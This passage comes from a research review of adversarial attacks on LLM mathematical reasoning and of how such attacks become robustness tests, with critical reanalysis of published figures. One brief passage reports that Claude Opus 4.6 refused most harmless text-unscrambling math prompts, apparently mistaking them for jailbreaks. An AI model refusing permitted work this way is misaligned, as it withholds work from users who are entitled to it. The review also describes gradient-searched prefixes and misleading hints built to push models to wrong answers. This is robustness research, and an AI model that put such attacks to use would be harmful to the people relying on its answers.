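Longer responses cost more money even when the answer is right, and an attacker could use triggers to slow a service down. In the geometry example, the response was 2,346 tokens long without the hint and 16,420 with it. On a calculus problem, R1 wrote 11,291 tokens with the savings advice, up from 5,602 without it, and then left out one of the conditions.

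The study doesn't report how much response length varies when a model answers the same unaltered problem twice, and the variation could be large. Suppose about a third of R1's responses to a problem fall outside the range from 0.6 to 1.65 times the typical length. If the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve, a second response would be over 1.5 times as long as the first in 28% of cases, over twice as long in 16%, and over four times as long in 2.5%. The first two figures match R1's results in the study, even though this calculation assumes no trigger.

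An easy way to test whether R1 really varies this much would be to count the responses that became shorter by the same factors. If the differences are due only to chance, about as many responses should shrink as grow. Random variation would have to be much greater to explain the distilled model's results, so the triggers probably did lengthen some of its responses.

### Added punctuation

Inserting punctuation is a simpler disturbance than inserting a sentence, because it adds no facts or suggestions. *ArithmAttack* (Ul Abedin, Qamar and colleagues, 2025) inserted full stops, commas, colons, semicolons, question marks and exclamation marks at random places, in numbers equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the word count. It did not search for placements that caused errors, so each model was given one altered version of each problem at each level.

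The tests covered eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on the GSM8K test set and 180 MultiArith problems. Accuracy usually fell as more punctuation was added. At the highest level of punctuation, Llama 3.1, the best model on unaltered problems, fell from 82.25% to 77.02% on GSM8K and from 99.44% to 83.88% on MultiArith.

The published attack success rates look much worse than these losses. (The printed formula contains the same mistake as the one in *MathAttack* and would give 146% for Mistral, so the published rates must follow the narrower definition.) Multiplying the success rate by the clean accuracy gives the share of all problems that went from right to wrong. Comparing this with the net loss shows how many went from wrong to right. The table gives the GSM8K results in percent, averaged over the three levels, with the last two columns calculated in this way:

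| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with punctuation | Attack success rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Mathstral | 77.6 | 72.5 | 19.8 | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek (distilled) | 73.8 | 70.5 | 20.5 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 61.1 | 52.7 | 31.6 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7 | 39.1 | 41.8 | 20.8 | 10.2 |
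| Mistral | 42.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 13.2 |
| Zephyr | 23.3 | 15.4 | 74.8 | 17.4 | 9.5 |

Mistral lost 16.7% of the problems and gained 13.2%, a net loss of 3.5 points. Most of its changes therefore look like instability rather than a loss of accuracy. A success rate counts only the losses, so it can be high for a model whose answers change with any disturbance. The net losses are better evidence that punctuation makes these models less accurate, especially for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

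Some errors also came from scoring. Ul Abedin and colleagues read the responses and found that their program had failed to recognise correct answers in 12.8% of Zephyr's MultiArith responses and 9% of a sample of Mistral's GSM8K responses. For most other models the figure was 0% to 4%.

Later tests cover stronger models. *GSM-Noise* found that noisy wording harmed open models from the Llama and Qwen families more than closed ones, and proposed having a model tidy up the problem before solving it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced typing errors into 100 items per task. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points in its "thinking" mode, which lets it reason at length. This was the largest drop among the leading systems compared. GSM8K was the most affected task.

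Extra reasoning did not protect GPT-5.4 against typos, which can destroy information. Irrelevant context leaves the original text intact, and *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding it changed GPT-5.4's net accuracy by at most 0.6 points when the model reasoned before answering.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, reason in vectors instead of written words. They calculate a short series of them, typically around ten, and feed each one back in as input before giving the answer. This takes less time and memory than writing hundreds of words, but nobody can read the intermediate steps.

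Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested whether such models are easier to mislead. Their white-box attack puts a few tokens in front of a problem x. It looks for the prefix s that makes

P(chosen wrong answer | s, x) − P(correct answer | s, x)

as large as possible. Like Wallace and colleagues' search for triggers, the program uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. Although it aims at a chosen answer, it stops after any wrong one, so the results count as untargeted. The attacker makes a separate prefix for each problem.

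These are the results for five-token prefixes on GSM8K, in percent. The success rates follow from the two accuracies:

| Model | Reasoning | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written | 40.67 | 25.33 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written | 77.33 | 61.44 | 20.5 |
| CODI | Latent | 56.00 | 3.89 | 93.1 |
| SIM-CoT | Latent | 42.67 | 0.89 | 97.9 |
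| PCCoT | Latent | 48.33 | 1.11 | 97.7 |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.33 | 0.22 | 99.2 |
| RoT | Latent | 24.33 | 4.22 | 82.7 |

CODI, which is built on Llama-3.2-1B, solved more of the unaltered problems than Llama did but lost 93% of its correct answers, compared with 38% for Llama.

Part of this gap may come from the attack rather than the models. An attacker can calculate gradients directly through the vectors a latent model reasons in, but not through written reasoning, because the model chooses one word at a time. The search may therefore work better on latent models even if equally harmful prefixes exist for both kinds of model.

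The black-box test avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues put irrelevant sentences containing numbers in front of each problem, using the same fixed collection for every model. A problem counted as solved only if the model answered correctly with every sentence. The latent models again lost a larger share of their accuracy than the two that write out their reasoning. They also lost accuracy faster with these sentences than with random tokens, while the other two reacted similarly to both.

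CODI seems especially vulnerable to numbers. In the white-box attack, number tokens appeared in 70% of the prefixes against CODI but in fewer than 1% of those against Llama. The attack cut CODI's accuracy from 56.00% to 7.78% when any token was allowed, but only to 26.00% when Chen and colleagues banned number tokens. Since the search targets a particular wrong number, some prefixes may supply that number for CODI to copy. Putting only that number in front of the problem would test this.

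To find out where the errors arise, Chen and colleagues swapped the reasoning between original and attacked problems. For example, they gave a model the attacked problem together with the vectors it had calculated for the original. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Original problem, original reasoning | Original problem, attacked reasoning | Attacked problem, attacked reasoning | Attacked problem, original reasoning |
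|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (written) | 70.67 | 35.33 | 32.33 | 70.33 |
| CoLaR | 27.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25.33 |
| CODI | 56.00 | 33.00 | 2.67 | 25.67 |
| RoT | 24.33 | 23.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

For Qwen3 and CoLaR, restoring the original reasoning almost completely reversed the attack's effect, so the attack worked by corrupting the reasoning. For RoT, the reasoning vectors hardly mattered. The prefix changed its answer directly, which suggests that RoT's hidden "reasoning" contributes little. CODI's results fell between these two cases.

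Chen and colleagues suggest that a long written solution gives a model more chances to notice an early mistake. This explanation fits the results, but all the text models in the study are small, and a larger latent model might behave differently.

### Training against distractors

If added text confuses a model, one remedy is to train it on problems that contain such text. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had a language model add irrelevant numbers to elementary problems. The new quantities had to be unrelated to the original ones and use different units. For example, one altered problem about how long it takes for 27 puppies to be adopted also gives the volume of their shelter.

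The researchers graded 310 of the altered problems by hand. About 76% were acceptable, 18% contained numbers that gave away part of the solution, and 6% no longer had the stated answer. Before training, they removed the worst examples they found. For testing, they wrote separate problems by hand.

Training on altered rather than original problems raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b from 42.62% to 50.82% on the simpler altered test problems, and from 22.02% to 28.44% on the harder ones. These percentages match gains of only 5 problems out of 61 and 7 out of 109. Llama-2-13b got slightly worse on the simpler set. The reported average gain of 8.19 points on that set is correct only if the result for Llama-2-13b comes from training on a mixture of original and altered problems. Because the test problems contained the same kind of irrelevant numbers as the training problems, the experiment can't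 show whether the models learned to handle other distractions.

A fixed set of distractors has another drawback, which is that the model may learn to ignore those and nothing else. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, therefore had a model invent new ones throughout its training. The same model plays two roles, the Reasoner and the Adversary:

1. The Reasoner tries to solve a problem eight times.
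2. The Adversary writes two misleading hints for the problem.
3. The Reasoner tries eight more times with each hint.
4. The Adversary's reward for a hint is the Reasoner's success rate without the hint minus its success rate with it. The Reasoner's reward is 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise.
5. Training makes the highly rewarded responses in both roles more likely.

If the Reasoner solves a problem in seven of eight attempts without a hint but only three of eight with one, the Adversary's reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If the Reasoner solves it only once in eight attempts without the hint, the reward is at most 1/8. Errors that the model would have made anyway therefore add nothing to the Adversary's reward on average. CatAttack's combined rate does not control for such errors in this way.

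The hints usually start with a correct step and then introduce a false one, such as assuming a symmetry that doesn't exist, so they aren't irrelevant text. In one problem about number bases, the hint claims that only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 can work. The correct count is 279. The paper presents an answer of 271 as a case of a model following the hint, but that response had rejected the hint and then left out the numbers from 1 to 8, a mistake the model could have made without being misled.

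Training improved the models on ordinary problems, with no hints added. The table gives average accuracy over seven collections of mostly competition problems, in percent. DAPO is a standard training method that also rewards correct answers, and it had the same training budget:

| Model | Before | After DAPO | After Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
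| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

The main reported gain for Qwen3-4B is 10.2 points, but DAPO alone gained 4.3, and Dr.GRPO, another standard method, gained 5.9. The misleading hints therefore account for perhaps four to six of the 10.2 points.

Changing the hints during training seems to matter, since the model improved less when Zhang and colleagues used hints written in advance, either by the untrained model or by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They also counted the training steps in which hints lowered the Reasoner's success rate by more than five points. With Gemini's fixed hints, the share of such steps fell from 3.9% in the first half of training to 1.0% in the second, as the model learned to resist them. With evolving hints, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%.

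The hints written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model also misled much stronger models. Adding one hint per problem lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy from 78.4% to 73.2%, and GPT-5.1's from 39.6% to 35.7%. The hints contained false mathematical arguments, so these results don't show that either model is vulnerable to irrelevant text, such as remarks about cats.

Whether the training protects against unfamiliar alterations is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on five collections it hadn't trained on. MATH-Perturb changes the structure and numbers of competition problems, and GSMIR adds irrelevant sentences to elementary ones. The other two sources, MMLU and OpenBookQA, contain multiple-choice questions, to which Gemini added distractors:

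| Test | Measure | Before | After Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, hard | Accuracy, higher is better | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| MATH-Perturb, simple | Accuracy, higher is better | 93.9 | 97.4 |
| GSMIR | Loss from distractors, lower is better | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU with distractors | Loss from distractors, lower is better | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA with distractors | Loss from distractors, lower is better | 19.03 | 16.21 |

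Losses from distractors are more informative about robustness than MATH-Perturb scores, which should also rise when a model gets better at mathematics. The loss fell by almost half on MMLU and by about a seventh on OpenBookQA, so some of the resistance carries over to other subjects. But this comparison leaves out the models trained with DAPO and Dr.GRPO, so ordinary training might have produced part of the improvement.

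The training made no difference on GSMIR, the closest of these tests to the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC and the NoOp problems. Qwen3-4B had lost only about three points there before the training, which left little room for improvement.

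## New numbers, reversed questions and scrambled text, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 the strongest models solved nearly every elementary problem, and adding an irrelevant remark about cats barely affected them. Researchers therefore made larger changes. They replaced the numbers, hid a number and asked the model to find it, changed a condition so that the usual method failed, or scrambled the text and left the model to restore it. Most of these tests change the correct answer, so each variant needs a new answer key, and a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret.

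### One problem in four versions

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The question is how many she sold altogether.

| Version | Problem | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 in April, half as many in May. How many in all? | 48 + 24 | 72 |
| Remapped | 30 in April, a fifth as many in May. How many in all? | 30 + 6 | 36 |
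| Reversed | Some in April, half as many in May, 72 in all. How many in April? | 72 ÷ 1.5 | 48 |
| Scrambled | The original, with the characters of every word in reverse order | 48 + 24 | 72 |

Remapping keeps the calculation and changes the numbers. Reversal provides the old answer and makes one of the given numbers the unknown. In the reversed question about Natalia, she sold n clips in April and n + n/2 = 72, so n = 48. Reversing the remapped version gives n + n/5 = 36, so n = 30.

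A model that solves the original but fails a variant may do so for any of three reasons:

- The variant may be harder. The reversed problem requires solving an equation, while the original needs only a division and an addition.
- The model may have memorised the original. GSM8K is public, and a model that has seen the answer 72 may not need to calculate it.
- The model may misread the new form. Scrambling turns "48" into "84", and a model that forgets to turn it back gets 84 + 42 = 126.

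These causes have different effects. A harder variant lowers accuracy even for models that have never seen the original, whereas memorisation causes a drop only when the model has seen it. A model that misreads the text should also make mistakes on an easier question that uses the same text.

### Changes that defeat the usual method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each problem, both with new answers, changing the text as little as possible. The original method still solves the simple variant, but the hard variant needs a more difficult one. The writers double-checked their work, a second person checked each answer independently, and the researchers reviewed every problem where the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the answer key.

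In one example, the task is to find the range of (x² + 3x + 2) ÷ (x + 1), meaning all the values it can take. The numerator equals (x + 1)(x + 2), so the fraction simplifies to x + 2 except at x = −1, where it is undefined, and it can take every value except 1. The paper's illustration wrongly excludes −1, which is the missing x rather than the missing value, and makes the same mistake in the simple variant. In the hard variant the denominator is x, so nothing cancels. The function is x + 3 + 2/x, which never takes a value between 3 − 2√2 and 3 + 2√2, or about 0.17 and 5.83. GPT-4o reused the method from the original problem and excluded only 0.

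All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals. Accuracy fell 15.8 points for o1-mini, from 94.27% to 78.49%, and 14.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, from 92.47% to 78.14%. The abstract's figures of 16.49 and 12.9 are the drops from the simple variants. The paper puts the drops from the originals at 10% to 25%, but in its table they range from 5.4 points for MAmmoTH2-8B to 31.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

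MATH has a training part, which developers may use to train models, and a test part, which they are supposed to leave alone. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from the first and 115 from the second. Comparing the two groups helps to separate memorisation from difficulty. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Training part: original | Simple | Hard | Test part: original | Simple | Hard |
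|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.68 | 87.80 | 77.44 | 92.17 | 95.65 | 79.13 |
| o1-mini | 93.90 | 93.29 | 79.27 | 94.78 | 97.39 | 77.39 |
| GPT-4o | 68.90 | 60.98 | 37.80 | 64.35 | 63.48 | 41.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.12 | 35.37 | 10.98 | 24.35 | 26.09 | 8.70 |
| MetaMath-13B | 32.32 | 7.32 | 4.88 | 5.22 | 7.83 | 6.96 |

MetaMath-13B shows the clearest sign of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 7% of their simple variants, while its score on the test part rose slightly. If the simple variants were just harder, scores should have fallen on both parts. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern more weakly.

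On the hard variants, by contrast, o1-mini lost 14.6 points on problems from the training part and 17.4 on those from the test part, so exposure to the training problems can't explain its drop. Its score most likely fell because the variants are harder, as their writers intended. The comparison isn't perfect, because the test part is also public and may have leaked into the model's training data.

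Huang and colleagues suspect a subtler kind of memorisation, in which a model learns a technique and applies it without checking that it still fits. This could affect both groups equally, so they looked for it by reading wrong solutions. They examined 20 errors from each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this cause. With a sample that small, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be from 22% to 61%.

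Their examples also allow other explanations. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit together is 1/12. In the hard variant, they are chosen in order and the second must sit next to both the first and the third, which leaves 10 × 2 = 20 favourable outcomes out of 720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the old problem and answered 1/12. In another variant, o1-mini listed both 10 and 13 when it should have given only the smallest solution, 10. The model may have recalled the wording of the original, which required all solutions, or it may have overlooked the word "smallest". It solved the problem in 15 of 20 repeated trials.

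Worked examples had halved MathAttack's success rate against ChatGPT, but here they helped much less. When the prompt contained the original problem and its solution, the larger closed models corrected 24% to 40% of their errors on the hard variants. But they also failed some problems they had solved without the example, and most models gained less than 5% overall. An example may mislead the model by showing a method that no longer works.

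The hard set has since become somewhat easier for models. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 72.40% on it, and the small open model Qwen3-4B later scored 73.9% before its Seirênes training.

### Alice's brother

Harder variants can't show whether models fail on problems of equal difficulty. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, therefore used a problem that most adults can solve at once:

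Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have?

If Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers made four versions of the problem with different small numbers and tested each model on each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. All the other conventional models in the main comparison scored below 40%.

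The calculation is the same in every version, so extra difficulty can't explain these differences, and the repeated trials make chance an unlikely cause. A wrong method can still give the right number. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, a model that repeats the number of brothers will be correct by accident. The researchers found such cases among the weaker models and corrected the scores by hand. When the stronger models got the right answer, their reasoning was also right.

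To test for misreading, they kept the first sentence and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that failed the main problem did well on these, with little variation between versions. They could read the numbers, add them, and count Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably combine these steps from the brother's point of view.

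The study also tested the effect of memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 after the problem became public in May, solved nearly all versions of it, but its accuracy fell sharply on an unpublished variant with both Alice and a brother called Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems made from the original template. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still did poorly on the Alice and Bob variant.

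The researchers chose the training data, so this experiment shows directly that exposure to a problem can raise a model's scores without teaching it a general method. It doesn't prove that this happened to Claude. A month is a short time for a new problem to enter a model's training data, and the unpublished variant may be somewhat harder.

Of the tests described here, this design comes closest to separating all three causes. It keeps the calculation fixed, checks the model's reading with easier questions, and controls what one model has seen. However, it uses only a few closely related problems, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

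Reasoning models did better on average, but their scores also varied between versions. In a variant about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8% and o1-mini 52.9%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored only 0.3%, despite scoring 94.3% on MATH-500. A merely unreliable model would be right more often, so this one probably made the same mistake almost every time. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% on this variant and two harder ones, with only small differences between versions.

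### Scrambled text and several problems at once

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, left the mathematics unchanged and scrambled the presentation. They used problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. The benchmark has 13 scrambling methods of four kinds:

- Substitution replaces words with defined code words or opposites, or inserts "not not".
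- Interleaving mixes two problems by line, word or character, and the model has to solve only one.
- Reversal changes the order of the sentences, the words, or the characters in each word.
- Grids arrange the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or in rows or columns that alternate in direction.

The prompt explains the scrambling rule and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it. The researchers used a program to confirm that every method is reversible, so the original answer remains correct.

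On average, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B. Gemini scored 98% when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. Qwen3 scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns. The problems were identical, so the gap between rows and columns must come from decoding the text.

Most of these failures, which the paper describes as fragile reasoning, could be failures to restore the problem. Models process text in tokens that usually contain several characters, which makes it difficult to rearrange single characters. Grading the restored text separately from the answer would show how often a model recovered the problem and then failed to solve it. The limit of 32,000 tokens may also have contributed to the failures. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000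 tokens and solved no problems, so many of its responses were probably cut off before it had finished.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7%, far more than the other two leading models, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals. Claude declined most prompts that required rearranging characters, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as jailbreaks. Its score on this test is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

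In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and graded only the last. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well, but Claude Opus 4.6 and all five open models became less accurate. The true decline may be larger, because the researchers counted any response that reached the length limit as correct.

The graded problem is unaltered here, so scrambled text, harder variants and memorisation can't explain the result. The researchers conclude that earlier reasoning permanently interferes with later reasoning, and propose that models should be able to clear their working notes between tasks. But a model given four problems may also do less reasoning on each. Comparing the length of the last solution with that of a solution to the same problem on its own would help to decide between these explanations.

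### Hiding a number and asking for it

The reversed version of Natalia's problem follows the method in *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A program hides a randomly chosen number from the original problem and adds the original answer as a known fact. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a natural problem, then solves it as a check. The program accepts the problem only if Gemini finds a single solution that matches the hidden number, and the text doesn't reveal that number. Otherwise it tries again. Some numbers can't be recovered. If the problem mentioned that Natalia had three cats, for example, it would be impossible to calculate the 3 from the total of 72 clips.

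The researchers tested 20 open models on six collections, taking ten responses per problem. The table gives some of the average accuracies in percent, before and after reversal:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled) | 96.6 → 96.5 | 69.0 → 74.2 | 56.8 → 37.5 | 41.8 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 → 84.7 | 62.2 → 64.5 | 40.0 → 31.8 | 32.1 → 22.9 |
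| Gemma3-12B | 93.5 → 93.8 | 74.2 → 71.4 | 20.7 → 33.2 | 14.3 → 46.4 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 86.5 → 81.8 | 50.4 → 54.1 | 8.2 → 4.3 | 1.1 → 23.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 57.4 → 42.9 | 29.3 → 29.9 | 0.4 → 4.3 | 0.4 → 7.5 |

Many scores rose when the questions were reversed, and the biggest gains were on AIME 2025. Llama3.2-3B solved none of the original AIME problems but 13.2% of the reversed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains were large because the starting scores were low and there were few problems. The percentages are consistent with a set of 28, so three or four easy reversed problems could account for Llama3.2-3B's gain.

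The method may also favour easy reversals, because the program accepts a reversed problem only if Gemini can solve it, which screens out some of the hardest. The hidden number may be easy to guess too. Many AIME problems ask for a remainder after division by 1,000, and a model that knows this convention can fill in a missing 1,000 without solving the problem. A reversed problem can therefore be harder or easier than its original, so the change in accuracy doesn't measure memorisation.

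A model's average score can stay stable even when many of its individual answers change between right and wrong. On MATH-500, several models failed reversed versions of problems they had solved, and solved reversed versions of problems they had failed. Related models tended to fail on the same reversals. The researchers suggest that shared training data may be responsible, though related models could also share weaknesses unrelated to memorised problems.

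A model giving the original answer to the reversed question, such as 72 for Natalia's April sales, would be more direct evidence. Models did this in 2.9% of responses on MATH-500, 1.4% on GSM8K, 0.4% on AIME 2025 and 0.2% on AgentCoMa, a collection from 2026. Zhao and colleagues note that the rates are higher for older collections, which models are more likely to have seen in training.

But the reversed problem contains the original answer, so a model that gives 72 may have copied it from the text. Counting how often models repeat the other numbers in the problem would test this. On GSM-Symbolic, where the variants don't contain the old answer, models gave it 1.8% of the time, more often than on the reversed GSM8K problems. The researchers state in a footnote that the reversed problems had the higher rate, but that is true only of a cruder reversal without the rewriting step, where the rate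 was 5.7%. Those texts still included the original question, so a model could have answered that instead. The researchers call their evidence suggestive and say that confirming it would require access to the training data.

Reversed problems may be more useful for training. The researchers trained four small models either on 1,000 GSM8K problems and their reversals or on the same 1,000 problems twice. The reversals gave the better result in 18 of 24 comparisons, though by less than 2.5 points in all but one.

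### Automatic remapping

GSM-Symbolic needed handmade templates to change numbers. The attack in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* has the open model GPT-OSS (120B) do most of this work:

1. The model writes a formula for the problem, such as a + a ÷ d for Natalia's clips. A program checks that a = 48 and d = 2 give the known answer, 72.
2. The model lists which numbers may change and under what conditions. For example, a count of clips must stay a whole number.
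3. It proposes new values, such as a = 30 and d = 5, and the program calculates the new answer, 36.
4. It lists the phrases to replace, and the program makes the replacements. "Half as many" has to become "a fifth as many", because "5 clips" would change the calculation.
5. Automatic checks reject problems with leftover numbers, damaged text or inconsistent answers.

The fourth step is the most delicate because a text may mention the same quantity twice. If a problem first gives chairs "a capacity of two people each" and later repeats that each had two people, changing only the first mention makes the answer wrong. Of the 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS had solved, only 732 remained at the end of the process. For the simpler MAWPS and MultiArith problems, over 90% did. No one checked all the remaining problems by hand.

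On the 732 GSM8K variants, GPT-OSS scored 87.84%, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) 80.60% and Gemma4 (31B) 74.18%. The paper reports drops of 12.16, 19.40 and 25.82 points, measured from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all the originals, though the other two models hadn't. Gemma4 had solved 1,627 of the full 2,000 problems, so it must have solved between 1,512 and 1,627 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right, or 80% to 86%. From that baseline, its drop is about 6 to 12 points, and the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives 1 to 7 points. These are rough estimates, since the 732 problems kept may be easier or harder than the rest.

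Even GPT-OSS's 12-point drop is probably an overestimate. A model that is sometimes right by luck will do worse when it attempts the same problems again, and with GPT-OSS's initial accuracy of 94.25%, this could account for up to about 6 of the 12 points. Running the original problems a second time would measure the effect. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty variants or from responses that the program couldn't read, a problem the paper acknowledges.

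Results on the simpler sets suggest that changing only the numbers rarely makes these models fail. GPT-OSS solved all 570 MultiArith variants, and all three models scored between 96% and 99% on MAWPS. GSM8K problems are longer and more varied, so they are harder both to solve and to alter correctly, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### Competition problems with annotated solutions

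*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies the template idea to olympiad problems. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. For each problem, mathematicians write a program that follows the steps of the solution and recalculates the answer when the numbers change. Other alterations keep the numbers but change names, wording or subject matter, or add typos or distractors. Experts also write variants that exploit unstated assumptions, and others that have no solution.

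The published example shows how an answer key can fail. Given a triangle's sides BC, CA and AB, the task is to find m + n, where m/n is the length of a certain segment in lowest terms. The answer-key program calculates the length as a decimal and looks for the closest fraction with a denominator under 1,000. The permitted lengths BC = 101, CA = 120 and AB = 40 give 6,212,409/448,709, whose denominator is too large for the program to find. It would return a wrong answer unless the organisers reject such cases or calculate with exact fractions.

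In the proposal's examples, rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typos in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The accuracies are all multiples of 10%, so they probably come from ten runs each. If so, a model whose true accuracy hadn't changed would still show a drop at least as large as Gemini's about 13% of the time. The organisers also chose these cases as examples of failure, so the results don't show how often alterations affect either model.

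Participants in the contest had to build systems that predict such failures. They received a problem, a model that had solved it, and a type of alteration, and their system had to judge whether the model would still succeed on most altered versions. They could use the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. In early tests by the organisers, a classifier based on the model's internal state was right 58% of the time and one based on its confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026.

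The plan was to use 180 problems, half of them never published. If models lose as much accuracy on variants of the unpublished problems as on variants of the published ones, memorisation of the originals can't be the main cause of the drop.

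## Turning an attack into a robustness test and reading the result

An attack only has to find failures in one model. To turn it into a robustness test, researchers have to estimate how often any model fails on the same kind of alteration and rule out other causes of those failures.

### Six steps

Suppose researchers want to know whether models can ignore a distractor in problems like the one about Jack's pens. They can build a test in six steps, each with a precedent in an earlier attack:

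1. Choose the seed problems, meaning the originals that the test will alter. MathAttack used only problems that the victim model had solved. A test should also include problems the model failed, since some of those answers may become right.
2. List what must stay unchanged, as MathAttack did by freezing numbers and names. Here the list would include the three numbers, who gives pens to whom, and the question.
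3. Generate the variants. CatAttack showed that one sentence can serve for many problems. "Jack's neighbour has 12 pencils" would do here.
4. Verify the answers. The researchers behind CatAttack solved R1's apparent failures by hand. A test also needs checks on the variants that models pass, because a faulty answer key can mark a wrong answer as right.
5. Add controls, such as the random words and positions that Zhang and colleagues tried in G2PIA.
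6. Fix the score before running any model, just as a targeted attacker has to name the wrong answer in advance.

### Variants that keep their answer

Choosing seed problems carefully makes it less likely that an added sentence will accidentally change the correct answer. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) takes GSM8K problems in which exactly one name from a list appears in both the story and the question, and replaces every pronoun with that name. Adding a sentence about someone else should then leave the answer unchanged. The paper calls this a guarantee, but it may fail when people in a problem share things. When Shi and colleagues wrote on-topic distractors for GSM-IC, they had to make sure that a sentence about one person's money didn't change what a whole family had.

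*DAGGER* (2026) adds distractors to problems in Bangla by having a language model return only the new sentence and its position, which keeps the original wording intact. But each new sentence refers to people or events already in the problem, as in G2PIA, so it can still change what the problem means.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) combined a search with a human check. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote distractors for medical exam questions, each meant to suggest a particular wrong answer. In one, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and "teardrop cells" is one of the wrong options. For each question, the researchers kept the distractor that most strongly led GPT-OSS to favour a wrong answer over the right one. Two doctoral students at a medical school then judged 100 altered questions and found none whose correct answer had changed. The true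 share of faulty questions could still be as high as 3%, but that is small compared with the 19 to 32 points that nine other models lost.

Automatic checks are less dependable. In the NoOp audit in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, two language models labelled the distractors, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Controls

Rerunning the unaltered problems shows how many answers change without any attack. CatAttack's unclear baseline left that number in doubt. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) gave 26 small and medium models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Each model's overall score barely changed between runs, but the small models answered only about 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. Models with almost the same score also differed widely in consistency, so the number of answers that change by chance can't be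 estimated from a model's score.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not replace rerunning the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation in the answers to each question into larger differences between questions. If a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another, at temperature 0 it will always get the first right and the second wrong.

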